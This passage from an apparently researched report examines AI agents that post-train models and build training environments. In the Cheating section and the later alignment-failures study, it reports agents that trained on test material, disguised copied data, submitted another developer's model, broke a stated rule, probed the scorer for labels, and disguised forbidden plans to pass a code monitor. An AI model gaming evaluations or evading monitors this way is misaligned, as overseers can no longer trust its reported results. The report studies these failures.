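| Trained by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9 | 6% |
| Base models with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1 | 24% |
| Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 36% |
| Trained by Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9 | 58% |
| Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 | 66% |
| Trained by TrainExplorer, using GLM-5.2 | 39.0 | 72% |
| Official post-trained models | 51.1 | 100% |

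Early progress is less impressive than it looks, because base models often fail by answering in the wrong format. A few worked examples in the prompt close about a quarter of the gap without any training. Rank and colleagues therefore expected scores up to about 30 to come fairly easily, and thought that going much further would take reinforcement learning, learning from stronger models or new methods. The latest agents are only a little way into that harder range.

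The scores behind the average also vary widely by task. The models that GPT-5.6 Sol trained score 94% on function calling, compared with 85% for the official models. They score lower than the official models on competition maths (7.5% against 29%) and creative writing (26% against 70%). Function calling mostly requires the model to produce exactly the right format, which a few hours of training on examples can teach. Hard maths probably needs abilities that a small model can't pick up so quickly.

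An agent-trained model that beats an official model on one benchmark has a partly unfair advantage, because the official model's developers were trying to make a model that was good at everything. This matters little for the targeted version of the argument, since a firm that wants a maintenance agent may not care whether it can write poetry. But the firm would care if the training had damaged the model's ability to read a customer's email, and PostTrainBench doesn't check for such losses.

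The runs use tiny models and tests that others have already written, and they are very cheap. Each pairing of model and benchmark takes up to $30 of chip time, and a full pass through all 28 pairings with Opus 4.6 cost $600 to $750 in model fees. Training a frontier model on long office tasks would cost vastly more, as Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 per task suggests.

### Cheating

An audit of the later runs in the original study flagged training on test material 23 times. Opus 4.6, the best agent at the time, had the most flags, with 12 in 84 runs. In one case it copied test problems into its training data and added a suffix to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. Kimi K2.5 repeatedly failed to train a working model, so it submitted the developer's finished model instead and said so in a comment in the script.

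GPT-5.1 Codex Max broke a rule that it seems to have more or less forgotten. About two and a half hours into its run, it noted that it wasn't allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's models. At around seven hours, after several failed attempts, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text the agent could see.

They also suggest that more capable agents break the rules more. The evidence is thin, since Gemini 3.1 Pro came second overall and was never flagged. But reward hacking is a risk with any agent that tries many recipes against a fixed score, so a developer who trains a sales or maintenance model this way would need a person or a tool to check for it.

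### Getting agents to train models better

Agents tend to stick with the first method they try. In PostTrainBench, nearly all used supervised fine-tuning, which means training the model to imitate good answers, and spent their time adjusting the data. *TrainExplorer* calls this strategy lock-in. To counter it, the paper adds a planning agent that lists possible methods from a library of over 300 papers. It also limits each experiment to changing one component, so that the agents can tell what caused a gain. With the same underlying model, these changes raised the score from 31.7 to 39.0. The share of strategy switches rose from 9.5% under Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, to 37.5%.

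Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, instead taught a model to train other models. An automatic pipeline built 281 training tasks from datasets with a usable score, which it found in research papers and on an evaluation platform. Stronger models attempted the tasks, and the team kept 324 sessions in which the agent avoided cheating and common blunders and measurably improved the model it was training. Fine-tuning the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on these sessions raised its PostTrainBench score from 13.1 to 30.0, slightly above GPT-5.5's 27.8 in the same set-up.

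A model can learn from examples how to train other models, much as it can learn other jobs. The examples Gao and colleagues used came from stronger models, so this isn't a self-improving loop. A loop would require the new model to train a better trainer than itself, which they didn't test.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

Most PostTrainBench agents apply methods they already know. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents had to devise new ones. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend, and one problem they study is how people could supervise a system more capable than themselves. To study this, they have a weak model, standing in for people, supervise a stronger one.

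Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a model with half a billion parameters as the teacher and one with four billion as the student. On the main dataset, each item was a pair of chatbot replies, and the student had to predict which one people had preferred. The student could learn only from the teacher's labels, many of which were wrong. The measure was the share of the performance gap recovered:

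PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the score the student would get if it were trained on the correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. The agents shared results on a forum, worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

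The gap between 0.23 and 0.97 overstates the agents' advantage. The people adjusted existing methods rather than inventing new ones, and they worked far fewer hours. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which let them tune their methods to the test. Some worked out the correct label for a question by changing only that answer and checking whether the score rose or fell. On a coding dataset, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked, without using the teacher. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

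Results on other datasets are better evidence. The team tested two of the agents' chat-preference methods on maths and coding, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods themselves. The better one worked on both. The other worked on maths but failed on code, because it relied on the untrained student's guesses, which were much worse on code.

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. The method had a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment, but here it gained only half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they elicited the model's own preferences poorly, because they tried only one way of asking. They may be right, but this was their only attempt at that scale, and they observe that the agents tend to find ideas that exploit features of the particular data and models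 they work with.

### Ten alignment failures

In an August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safety training).

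Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read a shared literature survey, proposed methods and posted their results on a leaderboard. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a monitor read their code before it ran.

For each failure, the score was the geometric mean of the shares of possible improvement that a method achieved on three to five benchmarks. A method that achieved 60%, 60% and 0% on three benchmarks would have an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent couldn't score well by improving one benchmark and ignoring the rest. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly harmed the model's general abilities, and kept one benchmark hidden from the agents.

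For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and almost always reduced the bad behaviour in Petri, an automated audit that holds conversations with the model. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the result didn't generalise. This suggests that a single test, however good, won't be enough to train a model for a new job.

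For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The main caveat is that the agents could see how their methods did and improve them, while the researchers couldn't. The comparison also sets the agents' best of about 150 scored methods against the researchers' best of about four. If 150 equally good methods were scored with some random error, the top score would on average be more than two and a half standard deviations too high. On three of the seven failures, no human idea passed the check on general abilities with a score above zero, so the agents had a low score to beat. Chen and colleagues accept that this isn't a direct comparison and see it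 as a case for dividing the work, with people choosing the benchmarks, agents finding promising methods and people refining them. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers were paid $150.

Starting from human ideas also didn't help the agents. Thirty runs that each began from a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 that began from the agents' own ideas. In the April experiment, agents with different starting directions had done much better than agents without them. The later agents used a stronger model and began with a literature survey, and either difference could explain the change.

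The monitoring caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Others made training data that imitated the benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past review.

In the experiment closest to each model building the next, a weaker model trained a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had to fix the ten failures in an early version of Opus 4.8, and was allowed only to create training data. It tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best, a dataset of only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on the audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

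This is a better result at a realistic scale than the null result with Sonnet 4, but the early version had already had some alignment training, and the agent was optimising for the same audit that produced the final score. Anthropic notes that it didn't test whether the gains would survive the extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks that a production model would normally go through. OpenAI similarly claims that GPT-5.6 Sol helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card doesn't mention this.

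### Research without a score

In all these experiments, people chose what to measure before the agents started. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents without choosing a measure in advance. They gave agents running Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how to describe and control a language model's personas. The other was how to detect when new data fall outside what a model of tabular data can handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and its own computing budget. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' results as they would a conference submission.

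They rejected both. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper got a 2 and the other a 1.

The agents handled the engineering well, reviewing the literature, repairing broken computing set-ups and running hundreds of experiments with almost no help. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first hypotheses were also sensible and resembled those the authors had started with.

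Both agents then gave up on approaches too soon. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent tested six approaches on small or artificial datasets, rejected them all within 14 hours, and spent much of the remaining time writing a paper that argued no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that inference "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

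Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. Both agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and again failed to produce anything original, though it found a more realistic dataset.

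Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they disclose this. The researchers also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic limits its use for frontier AI research. Still, the papers were poor enough that a friendlier grader would probably have rejected them too.

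Opus 4.8 is the model that beat the researchers' ideas in Chen and colleagues' experiment, so a lack of general ability can't be the whole explanation. It's also not clear that the agents lacked originality. A language model rated the novelty of their winning method for sycophancy at 39 out of 100 and that of the human ideas at 36, although this is weak evidence.

The lack of a score probably explains much of the difference. With a score, an agent can make progress despite bad judgement. A poor idea takes up half an hour and falls down the leaderboard, while a good one stays at the top even if the agent doesn't understand why it works. Without a score, the agent has to decide for itself whether an experiment was a fair test. If it wrongly abandons its best idea on the first day, it gets no later signal to return to it.

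A narrow search also does less harm when agents have a score to guide them. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 98% of the methods for sycophancy used the same basic approach. This did no obvious harm because the approach worked and the agents could keep refining it. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study narrowed their search just as readily, but around unproductive ideas.

By contrast, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The agents may just have had less to exploit. In any case, the comparison is imperfect because these agents also had to write a readable paper and meet the standard of a top conference.

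Failure is also harder to notice without a score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of research that looks convincing but contains serious errors that neither people nor AI systems catch. The NeurIPS authors caught the errors in this case because they had spent months on the same questions. A company that asks an agent to train a product-management model will rarely have anyone with that experience.

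One solution would be to train agents against the verdicts of AI reviewers, if the reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad. But both papers in this study were bad, so the constant rejections don't show whether the reviewers can recognise good work or just reject everything. Wen and colleagues conclude from their own experiment that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having ideas to designing evaluations. An agent that trained a model for sales would face the same bottleneck.

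## Turning an office job into training tasks

To train a model for office work, someone has to simulate the workplace, because the model can't learn by trial and error on a real company's customers, and devise a way to score the model's work. AI agents can now do much of the programming this takes. It is less clear that they can work out what good work looks like in a job they don't already understand.

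### A worked example

Suppose a firm that sells accounting software gets 1,000 enquiries a year. It has time to call a quarter of them and wants a model to choose which. The builder of the training environment first interviews the firm's sales manager about how she chooses. People in the industry told Epoch AI that writing good tasks depends more on knowing the field than on knowing machine learning.

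Next, the builder copies the firm's customer database, inbox and calendar software, and fills the copies with last year's enquiries. In a typical task, the model reads 50 enquiries, picks the ten most promising and books the calls. One copy of the software can support hundreds of such tasks. The verifier gives the model a point for each enquiry it picked that ended in a sale. This seems easy to write because the firm knows who bought.

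The model then attempts each task many times. A common training method compares the attempts with one another:

A = R − mean(R)

Here R is the score of one attempt, and the mean covers all attempts at the same task. Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If all attempts get the same score, every A is zero and the model learns nothing, so builders want tasks the model sometimes gets right. Several of Epoch AI's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% success rate, 64 attempts produce at least one success about 73% of the time.

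Early attempts also expose faults in the task. The model might get a perfect score at once by looking up who paid in invoices left in the copied database. The builder then removes everything dated after the enquiry and starts again. Epoch AI heard of a similar trick in coding, where a model finds the answer in a later version of the code.

A more serious fault may never show up in the attempts. Suppose last year's records looked like this:

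| Enquiries from | Received | Called | Sales | Sales per enquiry | Sales per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large firms | 200 | 200 | 30 | 15% | 15% |
| Small firms | 800 | 50 | 10 | 1.25% | 20% |

Among firms that got a call from the sales team, small ones bought more often than large ones. But the team ignored most small firms, and the verifier, which counts sales per enquiry, scores an unanswered enquiry the same as a refusal. Large firms therefore score 12 times as high as small ones. A model trained on this score learns to ignore small firms as the team did, and its score rises as it does so.

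Counting sales per call wouldn't fully fix this, since the team probably called the 50 small firms that looked keenest. The company would have to call a random sample of the rest and wait to see who bought. It might then realise that it didn't want to maximise sales, because some buyers cancel within months or need more support than they pay for.

### How Echoverse builds its applications

In July 2026, Microsoft Research published Echoverse, a system in which AI agents do most of this building. Pandya, Gupta and colleagues describe twelve simulated environments. Ten of them each imitate a type of application, such as email, team chat, online banking, health billing or a site for booking holiday accommodation. The other two each drill a single control that models often get wrong, one a date picker and the other a set of search filters.

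People write the "seeds", which are short descriptions of scenarios, tasks and features. Agents expand these into a specification and a list of testable claims, and then write the application. Testing agents check each claim by using the site and reading its database. Other agents group the faults by cause, and repair agents fix them. An application moves on to the next phase when at least 95% of its claims hold and no serious fault remains. No agent is the sole judge of its own work, and people supervise the whole process.

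Agents then write tasks based on records in the database. Before a task goes into the collection, a testing agent checks that it is possible. Unlike the model in training, this agent can read the application's code and query the database directly, so it can tell an impossible task from a hard one.

The verifier also relies on the database. For a booking task, it compares the database before and after the attempt and checks for the right booking. For a fact-finding task, it compares the model's answer with the stored value. A language model makes the final comparison so that "$288" can count as correct when the database has $287.62. The verifier isn't given the model's account of what it did, so the model can't pass by claiming to have finished.

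This is a much better check than asking a language model whether a series of screenshots looks successful. But it ignores any changes beyond those the task required. Pandya and colleagues designed it this way so that a model wouldn't lose marks for something harmless, such as starring an email. It also means a model could make the right booking, cancel somebody else's, and still pass, though an employer would judge that very differently.

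Every Echoverse task has an answer that can be checked against the database, such as whether the model booked a flat for four people on the right dates. Choosing which of 50 strangers to call about accounting software couldn't be checked this way, because the database doesn't record who would have bought it if called.

### What the training achieved

To produce training examples, GPT-5.4 attempted the tasks, and the team kept the 21,009 attempts that passed. They used these to train Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller open model, and tested it on 14 sets of tasks. Its average success rate rose from 36.5% to 67.1%, compared with 80.7% for GPT-5.4. Some of the results were:

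| Test | Before training | After training | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online banking | 76.6% | 94.6% | 92.8% |
| Email | 64.2% | 81.1% | 74.5% |
| Team chat | 8.6% | 46.7% | 76.2% |
| Lodging bookings | 20.5% | 37.6% | 50.4% |
| Date pickers of unfamiliar design | 34.0% | 52.0% | 94.7% |

The small model beat its teacher at email and banking, which can happen because it copied only the teacher's successes. But most of these tests used the same simulated applications as the training, so they show that the model learned to work in those applications. It improved much less on live websites, from 66.5% to 71.5% on one benchmark.

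A model that only copies successes never sees anyone recover from a mistake. Pandya and colleagues therefore gave the trained model a round of reinforcement learning in five of the applications, where it could learn from its own errors. They used only tasks that it solved one to three times in four tries. Its score on 125 new tasks rose from 58.8% to 68.0%, or about 11 more tasks. Its teacher, GPT-5.4, averaged 78% in those five applications on the main tests, so the small model probably still trailed it, although the two sets of tasks differed.

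### Shallow and broken simulations

Pandya and colleagues call an environment deep if a model can complete every procedure it is supposed to learn there and each procedure leaves a result the verifier can check. A banking site can be deep even if it lacks features that no task uses, but a lodging site that doesn't let the user set the number of guests is shallow, however many pages it has.

To test whether the kind of task matters, the researchers trained one version of the small model on "shallow" tasks, which are short and self-contained, and another on "deep" tasks, where early steps affect later ones. They tested both versions, and the model without this training, on two live websites, the recipe site Allrecipes and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. On Allrecipes, the model scored 80% without the training, 75% after shallow training and 85% after deep training. On Hugging Face,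 the scores were 48%, 48% and 65%.

They conclude that shallow training can be worse than none. Their explanation is that an easy environment never penalizes bad habits, such as repeating a click that does nothing, so the model carries those habits over to real sites. With deep training, the model ran out of steps on 9 of 37 Hugging Face tasks, down from 15.

The evidence for actual harm is thin. It comes only from Allrecipes, where a five-point drop on a few dozen tasks is about two tasks, and the two training sets were only roughly the same size. The advantage of deep over shallow training is better supported, since it appeared on both sites, but even the 17-point gap on Hugging Face is only about six tasks. The problem would still matter if it occurred more widely, because poor simulations seem to be common. One lab researcher told Epoch AI that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy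 website which isn't useful", meaning that people let an AI write the site without checking it properly.

Echoverse had bugs of its own. On the lodging site, models couldn't reliably operate the control for the number of guests, so it stayed at its default value and bookings failed. The control worked for people, so a human tester might never have noticed the problem. After agents repaired it, 15 of 24 blocked booking tasks became possible. On the forum site, repairs raised the number of tasks solved in one group from 0 to 36 out of 37. The chat application's verifier no longer matched the application's data and could grade only 34% of the tasks. A repair raised that to 99%.

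These faults can teach a model the wrong lesson, such as avoiding a good feature because it was broken in training. The score of a model trained on the lodging site rose from 16.2% to 38.5% after two rounds of repairs to the site. Pandya and colleagues measured each score on the tasks available at the time, so some of the gain may come from changes in the test. But they had a rule against making tasks easier to raise the pass rate, so it is less likely that the whole gain came from an easier test.

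More practice in the same environments soon brought little improvement on real websites. Going from 6,400 examples to about 20,000 raised the score on the live-site benchmark by less than a point, while adding environments kept helping. A developer who wants an AI with broad skills therefore has to keep building or buying new environments.

### What environments cost

Epoch AI's 18 interviewees also gave prices for early 2026. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though a very complex software task occasionally costs $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, but one interviewee estimated that a good copy of a product like Slack costs around $300,000. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter, and a developer who wants exclusive use pays four to five times as much. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year.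 By comparison, OpenAI expected to spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

At these prices, the 10,000 tasks for the job in the opening section would cost $2 million to $20 million, on top of the $24 million that Mechanize's figures imply for computing. Agents that wrote every task for free would cut the total by about 8% to 45%, which wouldn't be enough by itself to make training for a new job cheap.

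Agents might save more time than money. Several of Epoch AI's interviewees said quality control is the hardest part of expanding production. Experts are fairly easy to find, but someone has to manage them, check their tasks and make sure they aren't pasting in a language model's answers. Echoverse's testing and repair agents do some of that checking, at least for the software.

Skilled builders of training environments are expensive. In August, Google was in talks over a deal with Mechanize worth more than $1.5 billion, or over $40 million per employee, according to Dina's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026). Infobae's *Google negocia un acuerdo de USD 1.500 millones con Mechanize* (2026) reports that the deal would give Google some of the staff and a non-exclusive licence to the technology, and that investors had valued the company at $500 million earlier in the year.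 Google completed the hiring deal by September, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). Google was trying to catch up in coding and may have paid extra for speed, so the price isn't a reliable guide to what environments for other jobs are worth.

Mercor, which supplies human experts to AI developers, makes the most ambitious case for this market. In *The Economy will Become an RL Environment Machine*, its chief executive, Foody (2025), says that people pay to file a tax return every year, while teaching a model to file them is a fixed cost. He also describes a project in which 100 people looked for a model's mistakes. After six months, only 20 could still find any. Mercor then gave the model more tools and tasks that would take a person over ten hours, and all 100 could contribute again.

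Foody doesn't name the model or the project, and his company, Mercor, profits if developers believe they will always need more experts. Even if his story is typical, it somewhat weakens his comparison with a fixed cost, because Mercor had to pay the experts again each time the model improved.

### Designing training for an unfamiliar field

Some people who write about AI forecasting doubt that an AI could design a curriculum for a field that neither it nor its makers know. They accept that some of the work is the same in every field, so an agent that can spot an unstable training run in one can probably spot it in another. But it's much harder to notice that a model has learned a quirk of the simulation that won't help in the real job. In the sales example, the designer would have to suspect that the records reflected whom the team had chosen to call, and someone who had never worked in sales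 might not think of that.

Their opponents reply that posing a problem takes less expertise than solving it. A student reading a textbook can often say what confuses them before they can resolve it. Similarly, an AI could turn its own confusions into training tasks, learn from them, and then understand enough to pose harder ones. It would not need to start as an expert, and it could continue for as long as it had the computing power. Training the first model this way might be very expensive, but later models could learn from it or hand the work over to it.

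I think this reply is right about posing problems but skips over marking the answers. It is easy to ask which of the 750 ignored small firms would have bought, but a model can practise on that question only if its answers can be checked, which here takes real phone calls. The step-by-step method can work in mathematics because a wrong proof fails the check. Where checking is slow or depends on judgement, an AI could pose better and better questions without ever learning whether its answers were right.

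Echoverse gives the reply some support. Its agents wrote tasks that GPT-5.4 often couldn't do, including about half of those on the lodging site, and they confirmed that the tasks were possible without needing a model to solve them first. The small model then outperformed its teacher in two applications. So a system can set and grade tasks that are too hard for the model attempting them.

However, it did this with familiar kinds of software. People wrote the seeds, and GPT-5.4 had surely been trained on plenty of text about email and online banking. The agents could mark the tasks because they had built the databases, and they didn't have to work out what a good decision was. A fairer test would give agents the software and records of an obscure trade, with no expert to consult, and then ask people in that trade whether the tasks and scores made sense. Until someone tries this, the doubters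 have the stronger case on jobs that depend on judgement, but the evidence favours their opponents on jobs that mostly involve operating software.

### Whether better environments would speed up progress

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, expects better training environments to matter a lot without pushing AI progress above its existing trend. In Redwood's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), he argues that environments had been improving all along and had already produced a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. He thinks progress would slow without further improvements of this sort, but he disagrees with people who thought that labs had been training on poor environments and would leap ahead once they got good ones.

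He also points out that a billion dollars would buy a million environments at $1,000 each, or 100,000 at $10,000. He thought it reasonable to spend roughly as much on an environment as on the computing used to train on it, and put that at $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task. A reader of Redwood Research's blog thought this range was ten or a hundred times too low, and Mechanize's $2,400 is also above it. If the higher figures are right, it makes sense to pay even more for quality, because a bad environment wastes more computing.

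Greenblatt thought AIs that built their own training environments could in principle set off much faster progress, but he expected the effect to grow gradually, since AIs would help people build environments long before they could do it alone. His rough guess was that it would be about three more years before AIs could build good ones mostly by themselves, with people making suggestions.

Echoverse came out less than a year later and is fairly close to that description. His guess now looks too slow for copies of familiar web applications, although people still supervised the agents and checked the results. His argument about the trend has held up better. Echoverse improved a small model that still did worse on average than its teacher, which is weak evidence about whether the best models would improve any faster.

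In an August 2026 debate (*Ryan Greenblatt*, Dwarkesh Podcast), Greenblatt and Dwarkesh Patel disagreed about what had made environments better. Patel thinks AI became so good at coding largely because developers paid experts to turn their judgement into environments and examples, and he cited the reported price for Mechanize as evidence. Infobae notes that he is an investor in the company. Greenblatt gives more credit to developers' better understanding of what to build and to the large amount of AI labour they now use to build it. He thinks removing the last two doublings of expert data wouldn't have made a huge difference.

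Greenblatt estimated that labs spend 10 to 20 times as much on computing as on data. Patel replied that oil is only 1.5% of the economy, but the economy would stop without it. This is a good argument that expert data is necessary, but Greenblatt was talking about having less of it, and an economy can get by with somewhat less oil. The Mechanize deal doesn't settle the disagreement either, because Google was paying for people who know how to design environments, and both men think that knowledge is valuable.

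Echoverse fits Greenblatt's view of the labour, since agents expanded a few human descriptions into twelve environments. But the examples came from GPT-5.4, whose training may have drawn on a lot of paid expert work. Greenblatt suggested a more direct comparison, in which a current model designs one training process with today's methods and very few experts, and another with 2024's methods and many experts. He expects the first to do quite well.

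### Patel's objection to training each skill

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel also questions training models on one skill after another. Companies now build environments to teach models how to use a browser or make a financial model in Excel. People don't need to rehearse every program they might use, because they can learn on the job. If models will soon be able to do the same, he argues, this preparation is pointless. If they won't, then artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any job a person can, isn't close.

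The date pickers in Echoverse illustrate his point. The small model trained on 100 versions of a date picker but succeeded only about half the time on unfamiliar designs. Most people who can use one online calendar can use nearly all of them. GPT-5.4 scored 94.7% on the same designs without having trained in Echoverse, which suggests that the larger model generalised much better. However, OpenAI may have trained it on similar controls, and outsiders can't tell.

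This objection is also weaker against targeted training. If agents could build the training for each job cheaply enough, a firm might not care that its model never learned on the job.

Training tasks would leave out the parts of the job that nobody had thought to simulate. A new salesperson at an accounting firm might call a few small companies out of curiosity, find that they were keen to buy, and start choosing prospects differently. A model with a fixed idea of a good enquiry would keep passing over small companies until someone noticed and built a better training environment.

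Patel added in the debate that some work can't be simulated, such as running a profitable business or negotiating a trade deal. Greenblatt answered that developers could train models in many different environments where they had to adapt quickly, and test them on real tasks lasting a few days. Echoverse doesn't show whether that would be enough, because its tasks end within 100 actions and its applications change only when the model changes them.

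## Whether training in one field improves performance in another

The transfer version of the argument depends on skill at code and research carrying over to work such as sales. Researchers have mostly tested for transfer by training small models on one type of problem and testing them on another. Training on maths often improves performance on code, and vice versa, but neither seems to help much with questions about law, medicine or finance. The limited evidence from simulated office work is more encouraging, though it compares fairly similar jobs.

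### A transfer ratio

A simple way to measure transfer is to divide one gain by another:

T = gain in the untrained field / gain in the trained field

T is the gain in the untrained field divided by the gain in the trained field, both measured in percentage points. If training on maths raises maths scores by 10 points and coding scores by 3, T is 0.3. When T is 1, both fields gain equally. If the trained field improved and T is negative, the training lowered scores in the untrained field.

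*Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the numbers for a worked example. The researchers trained Ling-3.0-Flash, an open model with 124 billion parameters, to write small interactive web applications. Reinforcement learning raised its pass rate on MiniAppBench, a test of such applications, from 26.85% to 41.25%, a gain of 14.4 points. They also tested the model's other abilities before and after the training. The last column shows each gain divided by 14.4.

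| Test | Before | After | Gain | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing code in several languages | 25.80 | 28.00 | +2.20 | 0.15 |
| Following instructions over several turns | 74.30 | 75.95 | +1.65 | 0.11 |
| Reasoning over long documents | 49.20 | 51.40 | +2.20 | 0.15 |
| Reliability of factual knowledge | 18.67 | 20.50 | +1.83 | 0.13 |
| Competition maths | 82.14 | 82.40 | +0.26 | 0.02 |

The average ratio is 0.11, so ten points gained on web applications came with about one point elsewhere. There are no error margins for these tests, and a change of a point or two on any of them could be chance. But all five scores rose, which would happen only about 3% of the time if each had been as likely to fall as to rise. Jin and colleagues take the results as a sign of transferable skill. The results are better evidence that the training did no damage, which is useful to a firm that wants a specialist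 model that keeps its other abilities.

Some of the 14.4-point gain didn't carry over even to other web applications. The model gained 4.5 points on ArtifactsBench, which also tests interactive applications but with different tasks and grading. Within MiniAppBench, its pass rate in the tools category fell from 32% to 24%.

When the trained field barely improves, T can take almost any value because it is divided by a tiny gain. In one version of the experiment, the model earned a reward only if its application met every requirement, and its pass rate rose by just 0.15 points, too little for the ratio to be useful. Points on different tests also aren't equivalent, since going from 82% to 84% on competition maths may be much harder than going from 19% to 21% on another test. T is therefore safer to read alongside the gains themselves.

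### From maths and code to law and medicine

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares fields that are less alike. Its 16 benchmarks cover maths, code and what it calls knowledge-intensive reasoning, which includes medical, legal and financial questions and checking claims against tables. The paper describes maths and code as structured because their solutions follow definite logical steps in a precise notation. A legal question may require reading a long document, finding the relevant parts and weighing conflicting evidence. Product management and sales are presumably more like the legal question.

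The main experiment used three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each trained on 40,000 problems from one of the three fields. The copy trained on maths gained 3.1 points on maths and lost 1.8 points on the other two fields combined, so T was −0.58. Its coding scores rose, but it did worse on the knowledge-heavy questions, which caused the overall loss. The copy trained on code also got worse at those questions.

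Repeating the maths training with a different learning algorithm raised the model's maths score by 4.0 points but lowered its score elsewhere by 1.3 (T = −0.32). Repeating it with a different starting model, Llama-3.2-3B, raised the maths score by 6.5 points and the score elsewhere by 1.4 (T = 0.22).

Hu and colleagues treat these as the same result because in each case the trained field gained about five points more than the others. That describes the gap fairly, but it matters a lot to a developer whether scores in the other fields rose or fell, and with Llama they rose by a statistically significant amount. The combined figure also gives more weight to benchmarks with more questions, so one large legal test can outweigh several small coding tests.

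The third copy, trained on knowledge-heavy questions, got worse at those questions and better at maths. Hu and colleagues suggest that unstructured reasoning includes structured reasoning, so practising the first also trains the second. That would help anyone starting from office work, but this result is weak evidence for it because the model got worse at what it practised. The training may instead have taught the model to work through a question and finish with a clear answer, which helps in maths whatever the practice questions were about.

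They also compared 18 published models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. Models trained on maths, code or both improved by an average of 11.1 points on maths and 5.8 on code, but their scores on knowledge-heavy questions fell by 0.3. Across all 18 models, scores rose by 2.9 points in the fields their training covered and fell by 3.2 in the others.

Results vary widely around these averages. The version of Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder with 7 billion parameters gained 30 points on code and lost 23 elsewhere, while the version with 14 billion gained 25 on code and 24 elsewhere. Practice at coding probably didn't cause both the large loss and the large gain in general reasoning.

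Part of the explanation may be that the tests sometimes measure whether a model gives its answer in the expected format. For example, one finance model started from a version of Llama that scored 3.3% on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions normally answered yes, no or maybe. Random guessing would get about a third right. A score of 3.3% suggests that the grading program often failed to find an answer. If so, a change in score after training is weak evidence about the model's medical knowledge.

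T alone can be misleading when a model's scores fall. One of the 18 models, Arcee-Maestro-7B, lost 4.3 points in its trained fields and 7.4 elsewhere. Dividing the second loss by the first gives T = 1.7, which would normally indicate very strong transfer.

### Does maths training hurt coding?

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *Can One Domain Help Others?* that maths training helps with logic puzzles but hurts coding. They used the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and the "instruct" version, which its developer had already post-trained to follow instructions. They trained each version on 10,000 maths problems, on 10,000 rounds of a numbers game called Countdown, or on both. In Countdown, the player has to reach a target using every given number exactly once. The table gives the change in each field's average score and the resulting ratios.

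| Model | Trained on | Maths | Puzzles | Coding | T, puzzles | T, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Maths problems | +7.3 | +15.0 | −6.9 | 2.05 | −0.94 |
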